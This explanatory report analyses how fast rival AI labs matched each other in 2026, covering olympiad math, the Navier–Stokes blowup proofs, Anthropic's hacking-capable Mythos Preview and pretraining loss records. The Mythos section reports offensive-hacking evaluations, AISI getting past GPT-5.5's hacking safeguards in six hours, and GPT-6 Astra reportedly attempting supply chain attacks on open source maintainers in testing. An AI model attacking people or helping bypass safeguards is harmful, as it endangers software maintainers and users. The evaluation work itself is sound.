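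Forecasters had thought a gold medal unlikely. In early 2022 Paul Christiano gave AI an 8 per cent chance of winning gold by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament that year, superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, gave an average of 2.3 per cent, and AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. These forecasts were three years old by the contest, and DeepMind's near miss had already made them look too low. Still, two companies achieved an advance that most forecasters had not expected at nearly the same time, so a surprising advance is poor evidence that only one project has made it.

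Other groups soon followed. Within days, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five of the problems when they had it repeatedly criticise and correct its own proofs. The same model had scored only 13 points in an independent test without that procedure. In November, four months after the contest, DeepSeek released an open-weight model with a gold-level score.

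### Blowup with and without an outside force

The Olympiad problems had known answers. In 2026 AI began to settle famous open problems, among them one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. For a fluid of constant density, the equations are

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²**u** + **f**, with ∇ · **u** = 0.

Here **u** is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure and *ν* is the viscosity, or internal friction. The last term, **f**, is an outside force such as gravity or the push of a propeller. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can *blow up*, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Real fluids can't do this, so the equations would stop describing them at a blowup. When *ν* = 0, the equations become the simpler Euler equations, and mathematicians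 often work on the two together.

OpenAI published a solution on 8 September 2026. In its proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. The fluid forms a vortex that shrinks, stretches and spins ever faster, while the force stays finite. OpenAI's paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, points out that any flow can satisfy the equation if the force is defined as whatever is needed to balance it. But for a flow that blows up, this force usually becomes infinite too. OpenAI's AI agents added small ripples around the vortex, and the momentum these ripples carry cancels the infinite part of the force.

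On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of blowup with no external force (**f** = 0). The fluid starts in smooth motion and nothing pushes it afterwards. Zero counts as a smooth force, so their proof also answers the version of the question with a force, whereas a blowup that needs a force doesn't answer the version without one. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that nine days after OpenAI's announcement, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method can't work without a contrived force. The official prize problem allows a force, but most experts had cared about the version without one.

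The November proof also works differently. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it first uses a computer to find a flow that almost repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proves that an exact solution lies nearby. Experts had thought this route might succeed. Both groups checked their proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that lets a program verify every step.

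| Equations | Outside force | First group to prove blowup | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | Smooth | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Found 15 August, released 7 September |
| Euler | None | OpenAI | Found about 3 September, announced 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes | Smooth | OpenAI | Found 5 September, released 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes | None | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Released 20 November |

Each group overtook the other once. Alpöge and Buckmaster were the first of the two to get a result on the Euler equations with a force, but less than three weeks later OpenAI's agents had a stronger result without a force. OpenAI was then the first of the two to get a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, and eleven weeks later Alpöge and Buckmaster had a stronger one.

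Buckmaster described his work with Alpöge as a personal collaboration, and in the summer they used several companies' models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI used an internal model that it called much more capable than anything it had released. The dates therefore shouldn't be read as a race between two companies' best models. By November Anthropic had a very strong internal model too, and Tao notes that Alpöge used one to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long.

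### What OpenAI had heard

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company had been training its new model for only four days when it heard a rumour, on 1 September, that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. It decided to try the model on all the open prize problems, and on some easier problems as a warm-up. For Navier–Stokes, it gave some groups of agents the versions where the goal is to prove that flows always stay smooth, and other groups the versions where the goal is to prove that flows with a force applied can blow up.

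Nearly 100 agents solved Euler without a force in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other prize problems, gave them the Euler proof and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents solved Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after the effort began. OpenAI says it approached Buckmaster only after Lean had checked the proof, and that it wanted to offer a joint announcement because it believed he and Alpöge had solved the same problem.

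Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more than a rumour. In a public statement quoted in Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, he says the word "forced" was "a bright red flag" when OpenAI described its result to him on 6 September. He knew of hardly anybody else who was trying to get a blowup from a smooth force. He had also put drafts of the work into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and says he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained on them. He wrote that he was not accusing anyone, but in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), he said there was "so much circumstantial evidence".

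OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reproduces a stronger statement OpenAI made a day later, that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way. That period includes 15 August, when he and Alpöge made their breakthrough on Euler.

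By OpenAI's own account, it started when it did because of the rumour. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too." OpenAI may also have learned from the rumour which method to use, but it didn't need to, because the method was public. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had spent several years building blowups out of an infinite series of layers, each amplifying the next. By 2023 they had one for a version of the Euler equations, though with a force that was not smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says that both groups relied heavily on their work.

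OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*, OpenAI's Euler paper, cites Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and notes that they also use one layer to amplify a smaller one. The introduction to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper doesn't mention them. OpenAI solved the Euler problem without a force, which Alpöge and Buckmaster had not done. This is some evidence that OpenAI didn't simply copy them. But the proofs alone can't settle the dispute, because both groups could have taken the shared ideas from the same published papers.

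### Why rivals arrive together

Jumps coincide partly because research is published. Once Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had shown how to get a blowup from a rough force, anyone who had followed their work could see that one well-defined step remained, which was to get a blowup from a smooth force. In September, Tao (2026) wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that experts now widely expected this to be possible. Rivals also choose the same targets. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next prize problem to be solved.

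The leading companies also have similar amounts of computing power. NPR estimated that the Navier–Stokes proof would have cost 6 to 10 million dollars at OpenAI's public prices, an amount several of its competitors could easily pay. The researchers also know each other, and the rumour reached OpenAI within ten days of the first Lean-checked Euler proof, though Alpöge and Buckmaster had published nothing.

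Similar coincidences were common long before AI. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus and natural selection. They concluded that an invention becomes more or less inevitable once the culture has its ingredients. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 such *multiples*, which he had studied with Elinor Barber. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and 34 had more. Merton went further and argued that nearly all discoveries are multiples in principle, and that many look like the work of one person only because the others gave up when they saw the result in print.

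Merton's claim is hard to test, since he can explain any lone discovery by saying that others would have made it too if it hadn't been published first. Critics also doubt the lists of simultaneous discoveries. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that Ogburn and Thomas had grouped quite different inventions under one name. A list like theirs could easily include the two Navier–Stokes results as a single entry, though one result is much stronger than the other.

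The psychologist Dean Simonton argued in 1979 that multiples, discoveries made independently by two or more people, don't show that discoveries are inevitable, because chance alone would produce plenty of them. If the number of people who make a given discovery follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events, with an average of *m*, then the ratio of discoveries with three discoverers to those with two should be *m*/3. Merton counted 51 with three and 179 with two, so *m* is about 0.85. With that average, 43 per cent of possible discoveries would have no discoverer, 36 per cent would have one, and 21 per cent would have two or more. Nearly two-thirds of the discoveries actually made would therefore have only one discoverer. This is a rough estimate, but it means that one can accept Merton's whole list and still expect discovery by one person to be common.

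The intervals between discoveries matter even more for the argument about leads. The discoveries came within a year of each other in only about a fifth of Merton's cases, and were ten or more years apart in about a third. The history of multiple discoveries is therefore good evidence that someone else would eventually have made the same discovery, but much weaker evidence that they would have made it in the same month.

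AI companies probably make the same breakthrough closer together than Merton's scientists did, because more of them work on the same problem with similar tools. Suppose five projects work independently, each with a constant chance of success over time and an average wait of 12 months. The first success comes after 12/5 = 2.4 months on average, and the second comes 12/4 = 3 months after that. With only two projects, the average gap between the first and second successes would be 12 months.

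### Independent arrival and leakage

Outsiders can't easily tell whether two groups made the same discovery independently or one learned it from the other. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876, and historians still argue about whether Bell learned something from Gray's filing. The difference matters a good deal for a project that relies on secrecy to keep its lead.

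Suppose a rival would make the discovery by itself *D* weeks after the leader. If useful information leaks after *L* weeks, and the rival then needs *C* weeks to exploit it, the replication time is

*R* = min(*D*, *L* + *C*).

A secretive project can lengthen *L*, and it can lengthen *C* by revealing less detail, but it can't change *D*. If rivals usually make the same discovery independently within a few weeks, secrecy gains the leader a few weeks at most. But if rivals usually catch up quickly because of leaks, a project that kept its secrets could stay ahead much longer than the public record suggests.

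The two companies seem to have reached their Olympiad results more independently, at least in the final stage, since each had an unreleased system ready before the other announced its result. Their general approach was common knowledge by then. Navier–Stokes is a mixed case. If OpenAI's account is true, it started because of a leak that told it only that somebody had succeeded, and even that was slightly wrong. It might have tried the prize problems soon anyway, given how strong its new model was, but nobody can say when.

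To prevent a leak like that, a project would have to hide that it had found anything. Tao, quoted in Live Science, worries that mathematicians will now do this. He wrote that even a rumour can trigger a huge AI effort to finish a problem first, so researchers have less reason to share promising ideas. If AI companies draw the same conclusion, the gap between rivals may grow simply because they hear less about each other.

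Even a few weeks could be a long lead if progress were much faster. OpenAI's agents used their Euler proof to attack the harder Navier–Stokes problem and finished it within about two days. If a project could keep up that pace, which is far from certain, it would take about ten steps of that size in a three-week lead. Alpöge and Buckmaster made their Euler breakthrough nearly three weeks before OpenAI made its own, but they spent much of that time trying to turn a proof that Buckmaster called "the most horrendous I have ever read" into something a person could follow.

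## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump in one skill at one company

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it considered too good at hacking to sell to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Within weeks there were reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, was just as good at hacking. Those reports relied on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview and on tests that had become too easy. OpenAI did not overtake Mythos Preview until about five months after Anthropic's announcement.

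### Seven months above the trend

Hacking involves at least two skills, finding flaws in software and turning known flaws into working attacks, which is called exploitation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one score, using a variant of the method behind Epoch's general index. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

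Epoch adjusted some benchmarks because full marks were impossible. One, ExploitGym, contains 898 real flaws, but its developers estimated that only 60 to 70 per cent of them allow the kind of attack the test asks for. Epoch therefore counted 65 per cent as a perfect score, and found that any ceiling of 50 per cent or more gave similar results.

Mythos Preview's seven-month jump was about the same size as those of GPT-4 and o1, but its lead over OpenAI was smaller. GPT-5.5 came out within four weeks of Mythos Preview and was three months above the trend, so by Epoch's central estimates it was three to four months of ordinary progress behind.

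Both companies were above the trend in the same spring, so part of the jump may have been common to the field. Britain's AISI saw something similar in a separate set of tasks, which it rates by how long they take a human expert. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of task that the best models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and both new models were well above that trend. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. If the trend had sped up, Mythos Preview was less of an outlier than the seven months suggest.

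### Exploiting flaws and finding them

We can't learn much about finding flaws from Epoch's result, because the available benchmarks for that skill had become so easy that they no longer separated the best models. The other evidence looks impressive at first. In April, the number of serious flaws on public record across 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262 per cent above. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought Mythos Preview was as good as an elite human researcher, though the model had found no new kinds of flaw.

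But these organisations were also searching much harder than before. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and OpenAI had a similar programme. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities, but recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

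Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is a better comparison because its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl is only one program, and one of the most thoroughly checked in the world, so there may have been little left to find.

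The security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the model missed 42 per cent fewer flaws than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In XBOW's chart, Mythos Preview has about 11 successes for every miss and GPT-5.5 has about 7.5, or success rates of roughly 92 and 88 per cent. But Mythos Preview was expensive to run, and XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced results at least as good for less money.

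Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. These advantages could still matter, because people have to check whatever the model reports.

### Why GPT-5.5 seemed to have caught up

AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview. The first was from before training had finished, and the second was a stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners.

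AISI's most realistic tests at the time were two simulated networks. "The Last Ones" represents a company's office network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" represents an industrial control system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the early version was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* later reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got about the same results in AISI's tests.

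| AISI test | Mythos Preview, early version | Mythos Preview, partners' version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level tasks | 68.6% | Not reported | 71.4% |
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Not solved | 3 of 10 | Not solved |

AISI had originally scored the early version at 73 per cent on the expert tasks. With either that score or the later one, the difference from GPT-5.5 is within the margin of error, so the reports of a tie were correct for the version AISI had tested.

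The partners' version did better, but ten attempts is a small sample. If it and GPT-5.5 were equally good at The Last Ones, Mythos Preview would still lead by 6 to 3 or better about 18 per cent of the time by chance. If they were equally good at Cooling Tower, it would lead by 3 to 0 about 11 per cent of the time. The results on AISI's networks therefore suggest that Mythos Preview was ahead but don't establish it. The networks also had no active defenders, and the models weren't penalised for setting off alarms.

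The sceptics' other evidence came from tests that could no longer separate the two models. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, pooled the public results and put Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead. It relied most on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 old flaws, on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 81.8. Epoch thinks those scores left very little room to score higher. Some of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. The instructions also don't make it clear that a model must use the flaw described, so a capable model can lose marks by using a different one.

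The analysis also included a result from Microsoft's benchmark, which measures skill at detecting attacks rather than carrying them out. Epoch notes that this result, too, came from the early version of Mythos Preview. Once Epoch used the partners' version and added newer, harder benchmarks, the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was easy to see.

### When rivals reached the same level

By the time rivals caught up with Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a better model, Mythos 5, which it released in June. Mythos 5 completed 36.7 per cent of its runs on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, compared with 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark had both scored zero on the test.

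| Rival model | Released | Compared with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | Level with the early version, behind the partners' version |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026, to selected partners | Level on one benchmark, probably behind on complete attacks |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | Probably well behind |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 September 2026 | Ahead |

The June result comes from OpenAI, which said that GPT-5.6 Sol matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing roughly a third as much text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Claude Mythos rival GPT-5.6 Sol under government access*. ExploitBench is the set of Chrome flaws on which the British and American governments tested Kimi K3. Mythos 5 still scored higher than Sol, at about 80 per cent. Kimi K3 scored far below the leading American models, which averaged 76.2 per cent according to The Decoder. OpenAI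 also acknowledged that Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a well-protected target by itself.

GPT-6 Astra then got a perfect score. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra was also the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Roughly, a model at that level can break into well-protected systems without human help. The perfect score puts Astra ahead of Mythos Preview but can't show by how much. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored only 39 per cent on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or Astra may have learned about the older ones in training.

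Outside testers disagreed somewhat about how well Astra could attack protected targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that it could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened systems. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberate way in.

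Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI had spent five months building the test. GPT-5.6 Sol failed it every time, but GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of the runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested between 10 and 13 November, before its release, solved it in all 12 runs at a median cost of $168.

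AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and Zero Energy had no active defenders. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. These conditions may explain some of the difference from Irregular's result, but they don't explain why Sol failed and both Astra models succeeded, so OpenAI had clearly made a large advance between June and September. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

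The best estimate of when OpenAI passed Mythos Preview is therefore 4 September, 150 days after Anthropic's announcement. On ExploitBench alone, OpenAI had caught up in under three months. At the old rate of progress, the field would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November. When Google or any other company caught up is less clear, and AISI had not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy. AISI also hasn't published a Zero Energy score for any Mythos model, so the December result doesn't show whether Anthropic was behind by then, or by how much.

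### What Anthropic did with the lead

Anthropic used its lead mainly to help other companies defend themselves, including some that compete with it. The Decoder reports that roughly 50 companies had access to the model. Amazon's cloud division used it to strengthen some of its best-tested code, and Microsoft tested it too. Both companies develop their own AI models, though Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic. A company trying to dominate its rivals would be unlikely to help them repair their software. Some critics thought Anthropic restricted access as a publicity stunt, or because it lacked the computing power to serve more customers.

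Withholding the model did little to slow OpenAI. GPT-5.5 appeared too soon after Mythos Preview to be a copy of it. AISI thinks hacking skill is largely a by-product of better programming, reasoning and independent work, which every leading company is already trying to improve. Keeping a model private can prevent rivals from learning from its outputs, but they can still develop the same skill through these general improvements. Anthropic also published Mythos Preview's test results, so its competitors knew what was possible.

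Restricting access to a model might do more to slow companies that depend on distillation, but Kimi K3's poor results are only weak evidence of this. AISI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. This narrowing doesn't show whether withholding a model works either, because the closed models that the followers had matched were all older than Mythos Preview and belonged to a generation that Anthropic and OpenAI had already put on sale.

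The restrictions were also meant to give defenders time, and for a while the results looked encouraging. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. It is hard to credit Anthropic's restrictions for this, because attackers could have used GPT-5.5, a model of roughly the same strength that was on general sale throughout. AISI's researchers had needed only six hours to find a way around all the model's safeguards against hacking requests. OpenAI later strengthened the safeguards, but AISI could not check how well the final version worked.

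Attacks did increase in the autumn. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open-weight models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Resale can get around any restriction that depends on knowing who the customer is. However, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks were new, so the attacks aren't evidence that Mythos Preview's rarer skills had spread.

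By summer, companies no longer had full control over who could use their models. The US government pulled Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos, from the market, and then told OpenAI to limit its preview of Sol to selected partners. OpenAI complained that the limit kept the best tools from defenders. Such controls can delay the leader's products as easily as the follower's, so they don't necessarily lengthen a lead.

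### Does a jump in hacking mean a general lead?

Mythos Preview was much less exceptional outside hacking. Epoch had not given it an official general score, but *How good is Mythos?* used public results to estimate a score of 160 to 162, which would put it one or two months ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 160, so the two companies were roughly level. Anyone who judged Anthropic's overall position by its hacking results would have greatly overestimated its lead.

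Mythos Preview looked better on Anthropic's own index, where Todd calculates, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that it made about six months of progress in two. But the chart included only Anthropic's models, and Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index, so part of the gain may have been catching up. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to programming and to long tasks that a model carries out alone. Those skills are close to hacking and would also help most with AI research, so a jump in them could matter more than the general score suggests.

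Todd thinks the most likely explanations are chance or an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best models, which suggests it was much bigger. A rival with similar resources can usually match an advance that came from spending more, whereas a secret method might give a longer lead.

A lead in one skill could still be dangerous if the skill is hacking. Kaj Sotala's argument that a small edge might be enough applies where attack is easier than defence, and a state may already have tried to use Mythos's edge. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Financial Times report from June that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. There is no public evidence of what the agency achieved. But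 five months could be long enough to break into a rival's systems and steal its model weights, which the thief would still have after losing the lead in hacking.

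## OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal records of training progress

Outsiders knew about Mythos Preview because Anthropic chose to announce it. AI companies also use some models only internally, and any of these could be well ahead of everything on sale. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a record of training progress that included some of these models. The records show how different progress inside a company can look from progress in its products, but they can't show which company is ahead.

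### What pretraining loss measures

Training a language model starts with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict each next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. This produces a *base model*. Reinforcement learning then teaches the base model to solve problems, write programs and act as an assistant. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the base model predicts text it has not seen before.

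Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability *p*, and averages over all *N* tokens:

loss = −(1/*N*) · (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ).

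A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47 per cent. OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity.

Unlike a benchmark score, loss remains informative once models get nearly everything right. Companies can also measure it before the later stages of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

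### OpenAI's record

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes one as saying that this code makes a very good test because it isn't publicly available. A model is therefore unlikely to have memorised it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) hoped that AI companies would use loss to agree on common safety limits.

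The table shows some of the results.

| OpenAI model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from the later stages of training. The loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3.

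METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This calculation excludes the unreleased model. With other reasonable ways of fitting the trend, the later decline is four to ten times as fast.

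This would be a large jump on AI Impacts' measure, which is the number of years an advance would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. If the loss had kept falling by 0.022 a year, it would have been about 0.83 in November 2026 starting from GPT-4's level, or about 0.87 starting from o3's. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 was therefore three to five years ahead of the old trend, whereas GPT-4 and o1 were less than a year ahead of their trends on Epoch AI's capability index. But OpenAI made this gain over several models, and loss is not the same as capability.

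It's also hard to predict what a model will be able to do at a given loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. From the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two to three months at the new rate, or in about a year and a half at the old one. The timing therefore depends largely on why the loss started falling faster and whether the cause will last.

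### Why the loss fell faster

More computing power is an obvious possible cause. Loss usually falls as a company trains larger models on more data, though each reduction requires more computing than the last. OpenAI did not publish how much computing it used to train each model, so Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can stay at the frontier without enormous training runs. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. For comparison, 10²⁶ operations is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. OpenAI may still have spent much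 more on its training runs.

Better training data could also have helped. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with the methods and data publicly available in each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12, while better model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These models were much smaller than commercial ones, so the proportions may be different at OpenAI.

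The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Recent models train on more code, so they might have become better at predicting OpenAI's code in particular. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) provides some evidence against this. It tested 19 open-weight models on code, web pages and other text, and found that models that predicted one kind of text well generally predicted the others well too. OpenAI's test sample was small, though, and OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o, so it can't explain a break in 2026.

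Many people first thought that AI had started to speed up AI research. The best evidence for this is METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, interprets the assessment as showing that AI labour had roughly doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, and that a shortage of computing power had not held the research back.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by about two times, on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's speed-up came in 2024 with its reasoning models, when AI was not yet good enough to help much with research. Anthropic's came in late 2025, so it may have been the same advance in reinforcement learning arriving later, rather than a result of AI helping with research.

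This objection works for capability scores but not for OpenAI's loss, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and doesn't affect that loss. Even so, a doubling of research speed seems too small to account for a sevenfold change on its own. Davidson's figure is also for Anthropic, whose loss shows a less obvious break.

### Two years of research at once

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, close to the break in METR's chart, it had a new model called Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. OpenAI could then use computing power that its earlier pretraining had left idle. Outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs last three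 or four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been long enough for further, possibly overlapping, increases in scale. gw treats this account as a baseline that other explanations should have to improve on, without claiming that it is definitely what happened.

A sharp break in OpenAI's released models is compatible with no break in the research behind them. GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out 44 months apart, and the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.761, an average of 0.04 a year. If OpenAI's researchers had found improvements at this steady rate, but the company could not get most of them into a working model until 2026, the loss of its released models would have been nearly flat for three years and then fallen steeply to GPT-6.2 Astra's level. This is no evidence that research was steady, since a straight line can be drawn between any two points.

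Some improvements are also hard to see until a company trains a very large model. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that collected several such improvements while its large runs kept failing would get much of the benefit in its first successful large run.

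If gw is right, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up its stock of delayed improvements, but if AI is speeding up the research, the decline should continue or become steeper. OpenAI's unreleased model shows no slowdown yet, since its loss is 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's. But this is only one model, and OpenAI's chart apparently uses release dates for released models and the evaluation date for the unreleased one, so the two models may have finished training further apart in time than they appear on the chart. For now, accumulated research seems to best explain why OpenAI's break was so sharp, with some help from AI and more computing, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster.

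### Why capability scores show no such break

Neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's showed a similar break in early 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation that three METR researchers published on 5 December. A model's test results depend on the strength of its base model and on how well it uses extra tokens to work through a problem. The indices let models write as much as they need. OpenAI could therefore improve its scores in 2024 and 2025 by teaching models to reason for longer, while the base models changed little. If more of the gain came from better base models in 2026, the total could have kept rising at about the same rate. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says it has reviewed the note less thoroughly than its full reports.

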